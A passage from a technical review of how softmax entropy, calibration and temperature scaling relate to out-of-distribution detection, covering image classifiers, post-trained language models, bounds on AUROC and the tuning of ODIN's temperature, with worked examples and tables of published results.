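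The softmax alone does not cause the low entropy. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points. Far from all of those points, every logit approaches zero, so the probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K and the entropy approaches its maximum, log K.

Images cannot be scaled up indefinitely, because pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up images of random noise until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Most of the scaled images exceeded the valid pixel range, but when the researchers projected them back into it, each ordinarily trained network still assigned a confidence above 95% to at least 98.7% of them.

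The effect was milder on photographs from other datasets. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on house numbers and 0.764 on CIFAR-100. The last two values are high for images that belong to none of its classes, but still below the ID average. The theorem describes a limit that ordinary photographs do not approach, so it explains little about near-OOD images.

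Ulmer and Cinà proved that, under certain conditions, scaling a single input variable can drive a network's confidence to 1. This is particularly relevant to tables of measurements, where a value recorded in the wrong unit can be a thousand times too large. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) builds on this proof, creating OOD inputs from intensive-care records by multiplying one variable by 10, 100 or 1,000. For datasets on beans and wine, it uses factors of only 2 to 4 because overconfidence already appeared at that scale.

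They also proved that, in any network whose last layer is linear, confidence can tend to 1 in this way only if at least one activation in the layer before the logits goes to infinity. They cite earlier experiments in which the problem affected transformers for tabular data only marginally. This is probably because transformers usually rescale their activations to a standard size, which keeps the inputs to the last layer bounded.

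### Image classifiers since 2017

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. The best were Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolutions. The results of Guo and colleagues had suggested instead that calibration would keep getting worse as networks became larger and more accurate.

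Within most families, larger models made fewer errors on ImageNet but had a slightly higher ECE after temperature scaling. The amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect. For BiT, a ResNet-based model, the ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with both 1.3 million and 300 million pretraining images. Temperature scaling removes average over- or underconfidence, so these figures measure only the miscalibration that remains. Minderer and colleagues speculate that architecture accounts for much of the difference between families.

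Four years later, Hekler and colleagues found the opposite error, underconfidence, in three newer designs (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), but not in the ResNet and two older transformers they compared them with. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images and had an ECE of 0.094. If all of that error is underconfidence, its average confidence was only about 77%, so its entropy was probably too high, although ECE alone cannot establish that. The newer models combine new architectures with more pretraining and stronger regularization, and the study does not separate their effects. Regularization that keeps the logits small would be expected to cause underconfidence.

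Underconfidence can make a model's calibration look robust to a change in the data. On ImageNet-V2, a second test set collected by closely following the original procedure, the ECE of the newer models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in both groups, which offset part of the newer models' initial underconfidence and added to the older models' overconfidence.

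In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pretrained image models and tested them on known classes in new styles, such as sketches instead of photographs. They also found that larger models and larger pretraining datasets generally gave a lower ECE, though VGG networks and MLP-Mixers were exceptions. All of these images are ID under the label-based rule, so the results do not show how confident the same models are about classes they have never seen.

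Calibration rankings from ImageNet also do not carry over reliably to other fields. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned their models on four medical datasets of X-ray, ultrasound, skin and retinal images. On these datasets, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the models were old or new.

### Language models before and after post-training

A language model answering a multiple-choice question acts as a classifier, with its probabilities for the letters A to D as the softmax output. Developers first train a base model with an NLL loss to predict the next token of ordinary text. They then post-train it into an assistant using example answers, preferences between answers and other rewards.

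*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the ECE of six models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. It tested each post-trained model with both the plain prompt used for the base model and its usual chat format.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
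| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised every model's ECE, from 0.06 to 0.19 on average, and the chat format added another 0.03. Accuracy also rose. These figures are not directly comparable with those for image classifiers, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues included the probabilities of all four options instead of only the highest. Their measure is therefore somewhat closer to calibration of the whole probability vector, on which entropy depends.

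The reliability diagrams in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) show that post-trained models from four families have confidence well above their accuracy, while the base models stay much closer to the diagonal, where the two are equal. The post-trained Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters had an average ECE of 0.237 across the MMLU subjects, and GPT-4o had 0.212 on a set of medical questions.

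In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured entropy at successive stages of post-training. They put 22,267 factual questions to four published checkpoints of one Llama 3.1 model and calculated the entropy over the whole vocabulary for the first token of each answer. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

| Checkpoint | First-token entropy (nats) | Confident and right | Confident and wrong |
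|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.63 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| After training on example answers | 2.82 | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| After training on preferences | 2.15 | 21.3% | 2.8% |
| After training on checkable tasks | 1.94 | 24.6% | 3.8% |

Confident right answers also became more common, so the last two columns are both needed to work out what share of confident answers were wrong. If confidence were calibrated, that share would be at most 5%. It was about 4% for the base model, then 8%, 12% and 13% at the later stages. The 5% limit is a rough standard, because a geometric mean over tokens is not the probability of the whole answer. The fall in entropy may also overstate the change in factual uncertainty, since a base model can be unsure how to begin an answer as well as what the answer is.

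Huang and colleagues attribute part of the change to the same kind of loss that makes logits grow in image classifiers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\Delta$ measures how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is

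$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the margin $\Delta$ is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so a larger margin always lowers the loss, just as larger logits do for a correctly classified image.

They conclude that the largest logit must pull away from the rest and the entropy must fall to zero. This does not follow in general, because the margin can also grow when the rejected answer becomes less likely while the remaining probability stays spread over many other answers. Their experiments support a weaker claim. Over ten passes of DPO on Mistral-7B, the gap between the two largest logits grew from 3.61 after the first pass to 4.51 after the last, the ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. The same kind of training produced no runaway growth in Qwen3-8B.

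How developers score models may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better choice.

Base models are not calibrated in every setting either. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, measuring their confidence in the meaning of an answer rather than its exact wording. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered immediately, but they became underconfident when they reasoned step by step first.

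## How miscalibration limits a detector built on a classifier

A network whose softmax entropy is too low can still be a good detector, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. Miscalibration hurts detection when it moves scores across a fixed threshold or changes their order. A detector can also fail because the classifier has discarded the information that separates ID from OOD inputs, and recalibration cannot restore it.

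### Errors that keep the order

Applying a strictly increasing function to every entropy, such as halving it, preserves the order of the scores and so leaves AUROC unchanged, however badly it distorts the values. FPR95 does not change either, because its threshold, the 95th percentile of the ID entropies, changes in the same way as the scores.

With two classes, changing the temperature does not change how entropy ranks inputs. If the logits differ by $d$, the top class has probability $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$, so the entropy depends only on $d/T$ and, at any temperature $T$, falls as $d$ grows.

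| Logit gap | Entropy at T = 1 | Entropy at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.663 |
| 2 | 0.365 | 0.582 |
| 3 | 0.191 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.365 |

A threshold of 0.4 nats accepts the inputs with gaps of 2, 3 and 4 at T = 1, but only the input with a gap of 4 at T = 2. Raising the threshold to 0.6 nats at T = 2 restores the original decisions. The change in temperature therefore does harm only when the threshold is fixed in absolute units, such as half the maximum entropy or a value copied from another network. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What classifiers know what they don’t?*, avoid the problem by setting each threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores on held-out ID images.

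Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, applied temperature scaling to a two-class network that labels each pixel of a retinal image as vessel or background. The scaling did not improve the choice of pixels to refer to a human reader. This is a weak test of order invariance because the ECE hardly changed, staying at 0.038 with one uncertainty estimate and rising from 0.037 to 0.039 with the other.

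The distance between typical ID and OOD scores is a poor guide to detection for the same reason. In the table, the entropy at a gap of 1 is 6.5 times the entropy at a gap of 4 when T = 1, but only 1.8 times when T = 2, although the order is identical. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) gives an example from hospital records, with intensive-care patients as the ID data and newborns as the OOD data. The variance of the predicted probability was on average 1.7 times as high for the newborns. Of the study's three main Bayesian scores, this one had the widest separation of means but the lowest AUROC, 0.778, compared with 0.815 for the best. Most of its values were near zero in both groups, and a few large ones raised the means.

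### Changes of order with three or more classes

With three classes, changing the temperature can reverse the order of two inputs. Let input A have logits 6, 5 and 0, and input B have logits 6, 3.5 and 3.5.

| Input | MSP, T = 1 | Entropy, T = 1 | MSP, T = 5 | Entropy, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (6, 5, 0) | 0.730 | 0.59 | 0.472 | 1.00 |
| B (6, 3.5, 3.5) | 0.859 | 0.50 | 0.452 | 1.07 |

At T = 1, A is more uncertain than B because A's second class has a probability of 27%, while B's two lesser classes have only 7% each. A higher temperature gives more weight to classes with low logits. At T = 5, B is more uncertain because its lesser classes have 27% each, while A's third class has only 14%. The ranking by MSP also reverses.

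If B is the OOD input and A the ID input, the detector ranks the pair wrongly at T = 1 and correctly at T = 5. If A is the OOD input instead, raising the temperature makes a correct ranking wrong. The ranking reverses at about T = 1.2, so even a mild correction can cause the change. Fitting the temperature on labelled ID data favours neither outcome, because the fit does not depend on which input is OOD.

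Over a whole test set, the effect on AUROC is a matter of counting pairs. Call an ID–OOD pair corrected if the change puts it in the right order when it was not before, and spoiled if it was in the right order and no longer is. Then

$$\Delta\text{AUROC} = \Pr(\text{corrected}) - \Pr(\text{spoiled}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\Pr(\text{tied after}) - \Pr(\text{tied before})\bigr]$$

*Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) derives this identity for a method that moves a network's features, but it holds for any change to a score. If a new temperature corrects the order of 3% of pairs and reverses 2% that were correct, AUROC rises by 0.01. The paper also proves that AUROC can change by at most the share of pairs whose score difference shifts by at least its original size. A mild temperature therefore mainly reorders pairs with similar entropies.

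Belghazi and Lopez-Paz's results are consistent with this. They trained networks on 266 ImageNet classes and used 266 others as OOD data. For ResNet-50s trained with spectral normalization, which limits the size of each layer's weights, a fitted temperature lowered the ECE from 0.054 to 0.045 and raised the AUROC of entropy from 0.858 to 0.860, a change several times smaller than the variation between training runs. For ordinary ResNet-50s, AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.864. Their accuracy also rose from 76.2% to 76.3%. Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, so the before and after figures probably come from partly different networks.

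Studies of failure prediction disagree on whether reordering matters. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) reports that temperature scaling consistently and greatly improved the ranking of correct over incorrect ImageNet predictions, though it sometimes made the ECE worse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling improved the ECE but not the ranking on CIFAR-10 and on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models. It attributes this to temperature scaling being monotone, which is strictly true only for two classes. The direction of the correction may account for some of the disagreement. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), which covers 523 ImageNet classifiers, reports that those whose ranking improved had mostly received a temperature below 1 because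 they were underconfident. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks tend to be overconfident and to need a temperature above 1.

### Ties caused by rounding

Very confident networks can lose the order of their scores through computer arithmetic alone. Let $d_j$ be the amount by which logit $j$ trails the largest logit. Then

$$\text{MSP} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-d_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the other classes. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. At a lead of 17, $e^{-17}$ is 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the MSP rounds to 1. Inputs with leads of 20 and 30 then have the same score. With many rival classes the necessary lead is somewhat larger, because their exponentials add up. In the 16-bit format that some researchers use to save disk space, a lead of about 8 is enough.

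AUROC gives half credit for tied pairs. Suppose the MSP rounds to 1 for 60% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs, so 12% of all ID-OOD pairs are tied. If exact arithmetic would have ordered 80% of those pairs correctly, rounding lowers AUROC by 0.12 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 0.036. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) proposes a conservative version of the metric that gives no credit for ties, since the usual version gives credit even to a completely uninformative score.

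The loss can be large in practice. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that 32-bit rounding lowered a Vision Transformer's AUROC for failure prediction by 9% on CIFAR-10 and by 5.47% on BREEDS, a dataset built from ImageNet. The effect on a less confident convolutional network was marginal. The paper recommends either using 64-bit arithmetic or applying a temperature before the softmax. Some of the gains credited to temperature scaling could therefore come from reducing rounding errors, which researchers can easily check by repeating the evaluation in 64 bits.

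Rounding causes fewer ties in entropy than in MSP because floating-point formats are far more precise near zero than near 1. When the top probability rounds to 1, the small probabilities of the other classes remain nonzero, so entropy can still rank the inputs. FPR95 is also fairly robust to ties because its threshold lies among the least confident ID inputs. Ties at the confident end have no effect on it unless they include more than 95% of ID inputs.

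### A ceiling on AUROC

No detector can separate inputs that look the same in the data it reads. That data may be the entropy, all the class probabilities, the logits or the network's internal features. It has one distribution over ID inputs and another over OOD inputs, with densities $f_\text{in}$ and $f_\text{out}$. The total variation distance between them is

$$V = \frac{1}{2}\int |f_\text{in}(x) - f_\text{out}(x)|\,dx$$

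V is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (2024) uses 1 − V to measure overlap. V is also the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of values, which implies a limit on AUROC.

At a given threshold, let a detector accept a share $y$ of ID inputs and a share $x$ of OOD inputs. The values it accepts form a set, so $y - x$ cannot exceed V. A share also cannot exceed 1. The curve of $y$ against $x$ over all thresholds therefore lies on or below the smaller of $x + V$ and 1. AUROC is the area under that curve, which gives

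$$\text{AUROC} \le \int_0^1 \min(x + V,\, 1)\,dx = \frac{1}{2} + V - \frac{V^2}{2}$$

The line $x + V$ reaches 1 at $x = 1 - V$. The area up to that point is $(1-V)^2/2 + V(1-V)$, and the area beyond it is $V$. These add up to the right-hand side. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) applies the same formula to a different detection problem.

The best possible detector ranks inputs by the ratio of the two densities. Its ROC curve is concave and passes through a point where $y - x = V$, so its AUROC is at least $(1+V)/2$.

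| V | Lowest AUROC of the best detector | Highest AUROC of any detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.955 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.995 |

Building the best detector would require knowing the OOD distribution in advance. That is rarely possible, so real detectors usually perform worse. A measured AUROC therefore gives only a lower bound on V. An AUROC of 0.875 requires V to be at least 0.5, but a poor AUROC is compatible with any V, because the detector may compute a poor score from good information.

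### Temperature, retraining and the ceiling

Further processing cannot increase V. Any rule for accepting inputs by their entropy is also a rule for accepting them by their probabilities, which is also a rule about logits, and so on back to the image. The distances are therefore ordered:

$$V_\text{entropy} \le V_\text{probabilities} \le V_\text{logits} \le V_\text{features} \le V_\text{images}$$

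Dividing all logits by a fixed T can be undone by multiplying by T, so the set of possible acceptance rules stays the same, and so does $V_\text{logits}$. Changing the temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to 1, which can also be undone. So, apart from rounding, no temperature can improve the best performance achievable by a detector that uses the logits or the full set of probabilities.

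The entropy alone is a different case because many probability vectors have the same entropy. Suppose every ID input produces the logits of A above and every OOD input produces those of B. The logits separate the two groups perfectly, so $V_\text{logits}$ is 1 at every temperature. But the AUROC of entropy is 0 at T = 1, because every pair is in the wrong order. It rises to 0.5 near T = 1.2, where the entropies are equal, and is 1 at T = 5. Changing the temperature can make entropy reflect a separation that the logits already contain, but it cannot create one.

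Retraining can raise V, because it changes how images become features and logits. A classifier that gives every input the same output has a V of 0, and training it properly raises V. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) trained small convolutional networks on three classes of handwritten digits, with pictures of clothing as the OOD data. They froze the last layer's weights, which give each class a direction, in various arrangements. All the networks were about 99.5% accurate, but AUROC was high only when the class directions were evenly spread or free to train. An uneven arrangement leaves less room near the boundaries between classes, where an OOD input must fall to get a high entropy.

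Similarly, a new training loss can improve detectors that don't use the softmax. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that its loss improved both MSP and KNN, which measures the distance from an input's features to those of its nearest training examples. For SCALE, which rescales the features before computing a score, the far-OOD AUROC rose by 10.48%. These gains suggest that the features became more separable, although a higher AUROC could also come from better use of the same V.

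KNN uses features computed before the logits, so recalibrating the logits has no effect on it, and its AUROC is the same at every temperature. Its limit is $V_\text{features}$ even when the logits have lost most of the separation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs.

Pearce and colleagues estimated how much separation is lost at each stage. They trained each ResNet-18 on one of five datasets and used the other four as OOD data. For each network they compared the entropy with a density score, which measures how unlikely an input's last-layer features are under a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the training data.

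| ID dataset | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, feature density | Remaining shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.963 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.887 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.909 | 0.932 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.893 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.825 | 0.175 |
| Mean | 0.884 | 0.926 | 0.074 |

(The paper prints 0.7% as the shortfall for CIFAR-10, but its other figures and its mean require 10.7%.)

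On average, entropy's AUROC was 0.116 short of perfect. Pearce and colleagues attribute 0.042 of this shortfall to the softmax, which gives high confidence to some OOD inputs far from any boundary and low confidence to ambiguous ID inputs. They attribute the other 0.074 to features that OOD and ID inputs share. Rounding caused none of the shortfall in these networks. A better temperature might recover some of the 0.042, but none of the 0.074.

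Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that the split depends on how well the Gaussian mixture describes the features. A poor fit would be counted as overlap. The mixture also doesn't model OOD inputs, so even a perfect fit could perform worse than the best detector for those features. For both reasons, 0.074 is more likely too high than too low. For networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on images of flowers, pets, bean leaves, tissue samples or satellite views, the density score reached a mean AUROC of 1.000 and entropy reached 0.995. Pretraining probably helped, but the task was also easier because these datasets look very different from each other.

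### Does miscalibration cap every detector?

Calibration constrains a network's predictions only on ID inputs, so a perfectly calibrated network can give any probabilities at all to an OOD input such as an X-ray. Some authors nevertheless treat good calibration as a requirement for detection, or even as a guarantee of it. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) holds that a well-calibrated model should have low confidence on classes it has never seen, which the definition of calibration does not imply. The paper does report better OOD detection with its method, RefCal. But RefCal also trains the features with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of one class together and pushes different classes apart, so the gain may have come from the features.

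Poor calibration does not rule out perfect detection either. Suppose a network gives its top class a probability of 0.999 on every ID input but is right only 80% of the time, and gives its top class 0.99 on every OOD input. Its ECE is 0.199, which is very bad, but its AUROC is 1. This example and the calibrated network from the first section, whose AUROC was 0.5, show that ECE places no fixed cap on detection.

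Miscalibration limits a detector that uses a fixed entropy threshold in nats, but resetting the threshold on in-distribution data removes that limit. Miscalibration can also make an entropy score detect out-of-distribution inputs less well than the logits allow, though the best temperature for detection may not be the one that calibrates the network. Miscalibration of the logits does not in itself affect detectors that use the network's features.

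Calibration and detection performance could still be correlated across networks if the same training choices affect both. For instance, long training that inflates the logits might also discard features that help detect OOD inputs, though this would need to be tested.

### Accuracy, calibration and detection across classifiers

In the largest study of this kind, *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 pretrained ImageNet classifiers on OOD images from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that includes ImageNet's thousand classes. They removed the ID classes and any class that was a broader or narrower version of one, such as "bear" when "brown bear" is an ID class. They also removed objects that usually appear together with an ID class, such as pool balls, which appear with pool tables.

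The benchmark adapts its difficulty to each classifier. For every remaining class, Galil and colleagues used 150 images to measure the classifier's average MSP and kept another 50 for testing. They sorted the classes by average MSP and took eleven groups of a thousand classes each, from level 0, where confidence was lowest, to level 10, where it was highest. At level 10, AUROC was close to chance. The viceroy butterfly was in this level for most or all classifiers. It mimics the monarch, which is an ID class, and every classifier in the study labelled more than half of the viceroy images as monarchs.

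They then computed rank correlations between OOD AUROC and properties of the classifiers.

| Property | All classifiers | Most accurate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 to 0.73 (levels 0–8) | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| AUROC for failure prediction | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.54 to 0.77 |

Averaged over all levels, the correlation between accuracy and OOD detection performance was 0.65. Among the best classifiers, the ability to rank right predictions above wrong ones predicted detection performance better than accuracy did. Each classifier has its own OOD classes at each level, so these figures compare performance at a similar relative difficulty, and two classifiers with the same AUROC may have been tested on quite different images.

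Galil and colleagues did not correlate ECE with OOD detection, so their study does not test the claim about calibration directly. The claim also cannot be inferred by combining two related correlations. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* found a correlation of −0.5 between ECE and AUROC for failure prediction, and Galil and colleagues found one of 0.43 between AUROC for failure prediction and OOD AUROC at the median difficulty. Even if both figures came from the same classifiers, they would allow any correlation between ECE and OOD AUROC from about −1.00 to 0.57.

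Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, report both ECE and OOD AUROC for each of 56 ResNet-50s. They ran 21 detectors on each network with eight OOD datasets. The networks were all trained on ImageNet and differed only in how their developers had trained them. Across all the networks, the correlation between OOD AUROC and accuracy was only 0.04.

The correlation between accuracy and detection performance was near zero overall, but it changed with accuracy. Up to the 76% accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, more accurate networks were better detectors, with a correlation of 0.38. Above that, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the strong regularization in modern training recipes compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits, which makes ID and OOD inputs overlap more. Galil and colleagues also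 varied the architecture and relied mainly on MSP, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

A classifier's calibration can improve while its OOD detection gets worse, as one series within the 56 networks shows. These networks were trained adversarially, which means that small, deliberately harmful changes were added to the training images. As the permitted size of these changes grew from 0 to 0.5, the ECE fell from 0.035 to below 0.02, and the average OOD AUROC fell from 0.889 to 0.875. At a size of 5, the ECE was 0.127, the AUROC was 0.745 and accuracy had dropped from 76% to 56%.

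Part of the link between accuracy and MSP detection follows from the make-up of the ID test set. If a classifier has accuracy $a$, its OOD AUROC is an average over right and wrong predictions:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_\text{right} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_\text{wrong}$$

For MSP, Krumpl and colleagues found average AUROCs of 0.907 on correctly classified ID images and 0.677 on misclassified ones, which tend to have low confidence, as OOD images do. The overall AUROC is 0.852 at 76% accuracy and would be 0.875 at 86% if the values for the two groups stayed the same. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers, scored 0.897 on both groups, so higher accuracy would not raise its overall AUROC in this way. It was also no better than chance at failure prediction, with an AUROC of 0.500, compared with 0.848 for MSP.

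The choice of detector mattered about as much as these correlations suggest. The combination of network and detector explained 21% of the variance in AUROC, far more than either did alone, and the type of OOD data explained 34%. Each network has a single ECE, which cannot capture an effect that differs between detectors.

Smaller comparisons have given mixed results. *VOLTA* (2026) trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. Its own method had an AUROC of 0.802, while two alternatives with considerably worse calibration (each with an ECE above 0.04) reached 0.842 and 0.861.

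*A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary cross-entropy training with evidential training, in which the outputs represent amounts of evidence for each class. It tests six designs on one collection of ultrasound images, with fetal scans as the OOD data.

| Training | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | AUROC of raw MSP |
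|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential (3 designs) | 0.051 to 0.060 | 0.039 to 0.044 | 0.960 to 0.961 |
| Cross-entropy (3 designs) | 0.077 to 0.085 | 0.025 to 0.031 | 0.936 to 0.948 |

The group with the lower ECE on raw outputs detects better, but it has the higher ECE after temperature scaling. The raw ECE is the fairer comparison here because Song and colleagues computed these AUROCs from unscaled outputs. Still, the example shows that a correlation between ECE and detection across networks can change sign depending on whether ECE is measured before or after scaling. On their second collection, with lung scans as the OOD data, cross-entropy training had the lower ECE both before and after scaling, and the differences in AUROC were small compared with the variation between training runs.

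### Entropy compared with other scores

If the score can discard information in the logits, changing the score may help more than recalibrating the network. Entropy usually does a little better than MSP. In the ResNet-18 experiments of Pearce and colleagues, using entropy instead of MSP raised the mean AUROC from 0.877 to 0.884, with the largest gain on CIFAR-100, from 0.786 to 0.806. With 100 classes, outputs with the same MSP can differ more in entropy. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz found that entropy clearly outperformed their other scores, including MSP and the gap between the two largest probabilities.

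Galil and colleagues found that entropy improved on MSP in most cases across their classifiers, though the median gain disappeared at difficulty levels 7 to 9. They also tested dropout at prediction time, averaging 30 random passes and taking the entropy of the average. Most of this method's advantage over MSP came from using entropy, and the extra passes added only a little.

The largest logit, without softmax, was a less reliable substitute. Unlike entropy, it depends on the overall level of the logits as well as the differences between them. Using it made most of the 525 classifiers worse at detection, but it improved one large Vision Transformer by 10.6%, and that combination was the best in the study. ODIN, which uses temperature scaling and slightly changes the image, also helped some classifiers a great deal and harmed others.

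Using features instead of logits carries a similar risk. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz tried the kind of density score that beat entropy in Pearce and colleagues' experiments, but could not make it competitive. They suspect that 266 classes were too many for it. The network computes the entropies from the features, so the features must have contained at least as much separation between ID and OOD data, but a density model fitted to ID data alone did not capture it.

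## Temperature scaling and its effect on detection

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number, T. This changes a classifier's calibration but not its weights, features or predicted classes, so comparing detection before and after scaling is close to a controlled experiment. To calibrate a network, researchers fit T to labelled ID data, which typically gives a value within a small factor of 1. The detector ODIN instead uses T to separate ID from OOD inputs, mostly with a value of 1,000, which destroys the network's calibration.

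### Fitting the temperature

Fitting T requires a trained network and labelled ID images held out from training. The network computes the logits of these images once, and a search finds the T that gives the lowest mean NLL. The same T then applies to every later input. Song and colleagues set aside 5% of each ultrasound collection for this step, which was only 219 images in the smaller one. They tried 300 temperatures from 0.25 to 4, each about 1% above the last, and widened the range to 0.05–10 if the best value lay at either end.

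The fitted temperature makes the mean entropy equal to the mean NLL on the held-out data. This follows from the earlier formula for the slope of the mean NLL as the logits grow, with $s = 1/T$ as the scale. The formula itself comes from writing out both quantities for one image with true class $y$:

$$\text{NLL} = \log\sum_k e^{s z_k} - s z_y, \qquad H = \log\sum_k e^{s z_k} - s\sum_k p_k z_k$$

The NLL and the entropy have the same first term, so the NLL minus the entropy is $s(\sum_k p_k z_k - z_y)$, which is $s$ times the slope of the NLL. At the scale that minimizes the mean NLL, the slopes average to zero over the held-out images, so the mean NLL equals the mean entropy. This scale is easy to find because the mean slope never decreases as $s$ grows, which rules out separate local minima. As in training, however, there is no best scale if the network classifies every image correctly.

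Temperature scaling thus repeats the adjustment that training makes, but on images with a realistic error rate. The equality is also a quick way to check an implementation, because if the two means differ noticeably on the fitting data, the search has not reached the minimum.

A single temperature can match the two averages, but it generally cannot correct the entropy of each input. Suppose a two-class network has two equal-sized groups of ID inputs. In the first group, the logits differ by 4 and 90% of predictions are correct. In the second, they differ by 1 and 80% are correct. The fitted temperature is 1.50.

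| Group | Entropy of true frequencies | Entropy, T = 1 | NLL, T = 1 | Entropy, T = 1.5 | NLL, T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 4, 90% right | 0.325 | 0.090 | 0.418 | 0.241 | 0.334 |
| Gap of 1, 80% right | 0.500 | 0.582 | 0.513 | 0.641 | 0.548 |
| Mean | 0.413 | 0.336 | 0.466 | 0.441 | 0.441 |

Scaling brings the mean entropy of both groups to 0.441 nats. The first group's entropy is still too low, but closer to the true value. The second group was already underconfident, and scaling makes its entropy even less accurate. A higher temperature raises the entropy of both groups, so it cannot correct errors in opposite directions.

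Any effect on detection is a by-product, because the fit uses ID data alone.

### ODIN's temperature

Liang and colleagues tuned T directly for detection. They tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and, for each OOD dataset, kept the one with the lowest FPR95 on 1,000 held-out OOD images. Before scoring an image, ODIN also shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top softmax probability, which tends to raise it more for ID images than for OOD images. Liang and colleagues tuned the size of this shift together with T.

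The best temperature was 1,000, the highest tested, in 55 of the study's 66 combinations of network, training set and OOD dataset. In the other 11, it was 1. Eight of those 11 used random noise as the OOD data. The remaining three covered the hardest task, in which networks trained on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes had to detect images from the other 20. On that task, ODIN raised AUROC by only 0.012 or 0.013, all of it from the pixel shift.

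For networks trained on CIFAR-10, tuning ODIN on cropped LSUN scene photographs gave T = 1,000 and no pixel shift. Applying those settings to other datasets therefore shows the effect of temperature alone, which accounted for most of ODIN's improvement on them. The table gives FPR95 for ordinary MSP, for those settings, and for settings tuned on each dataset, which include the shift.

| Network | OOD images | T = 1 | T = 1,000 | T = 1,000 and pixel shift |
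|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DenseNet | iSUN (scenes) | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |
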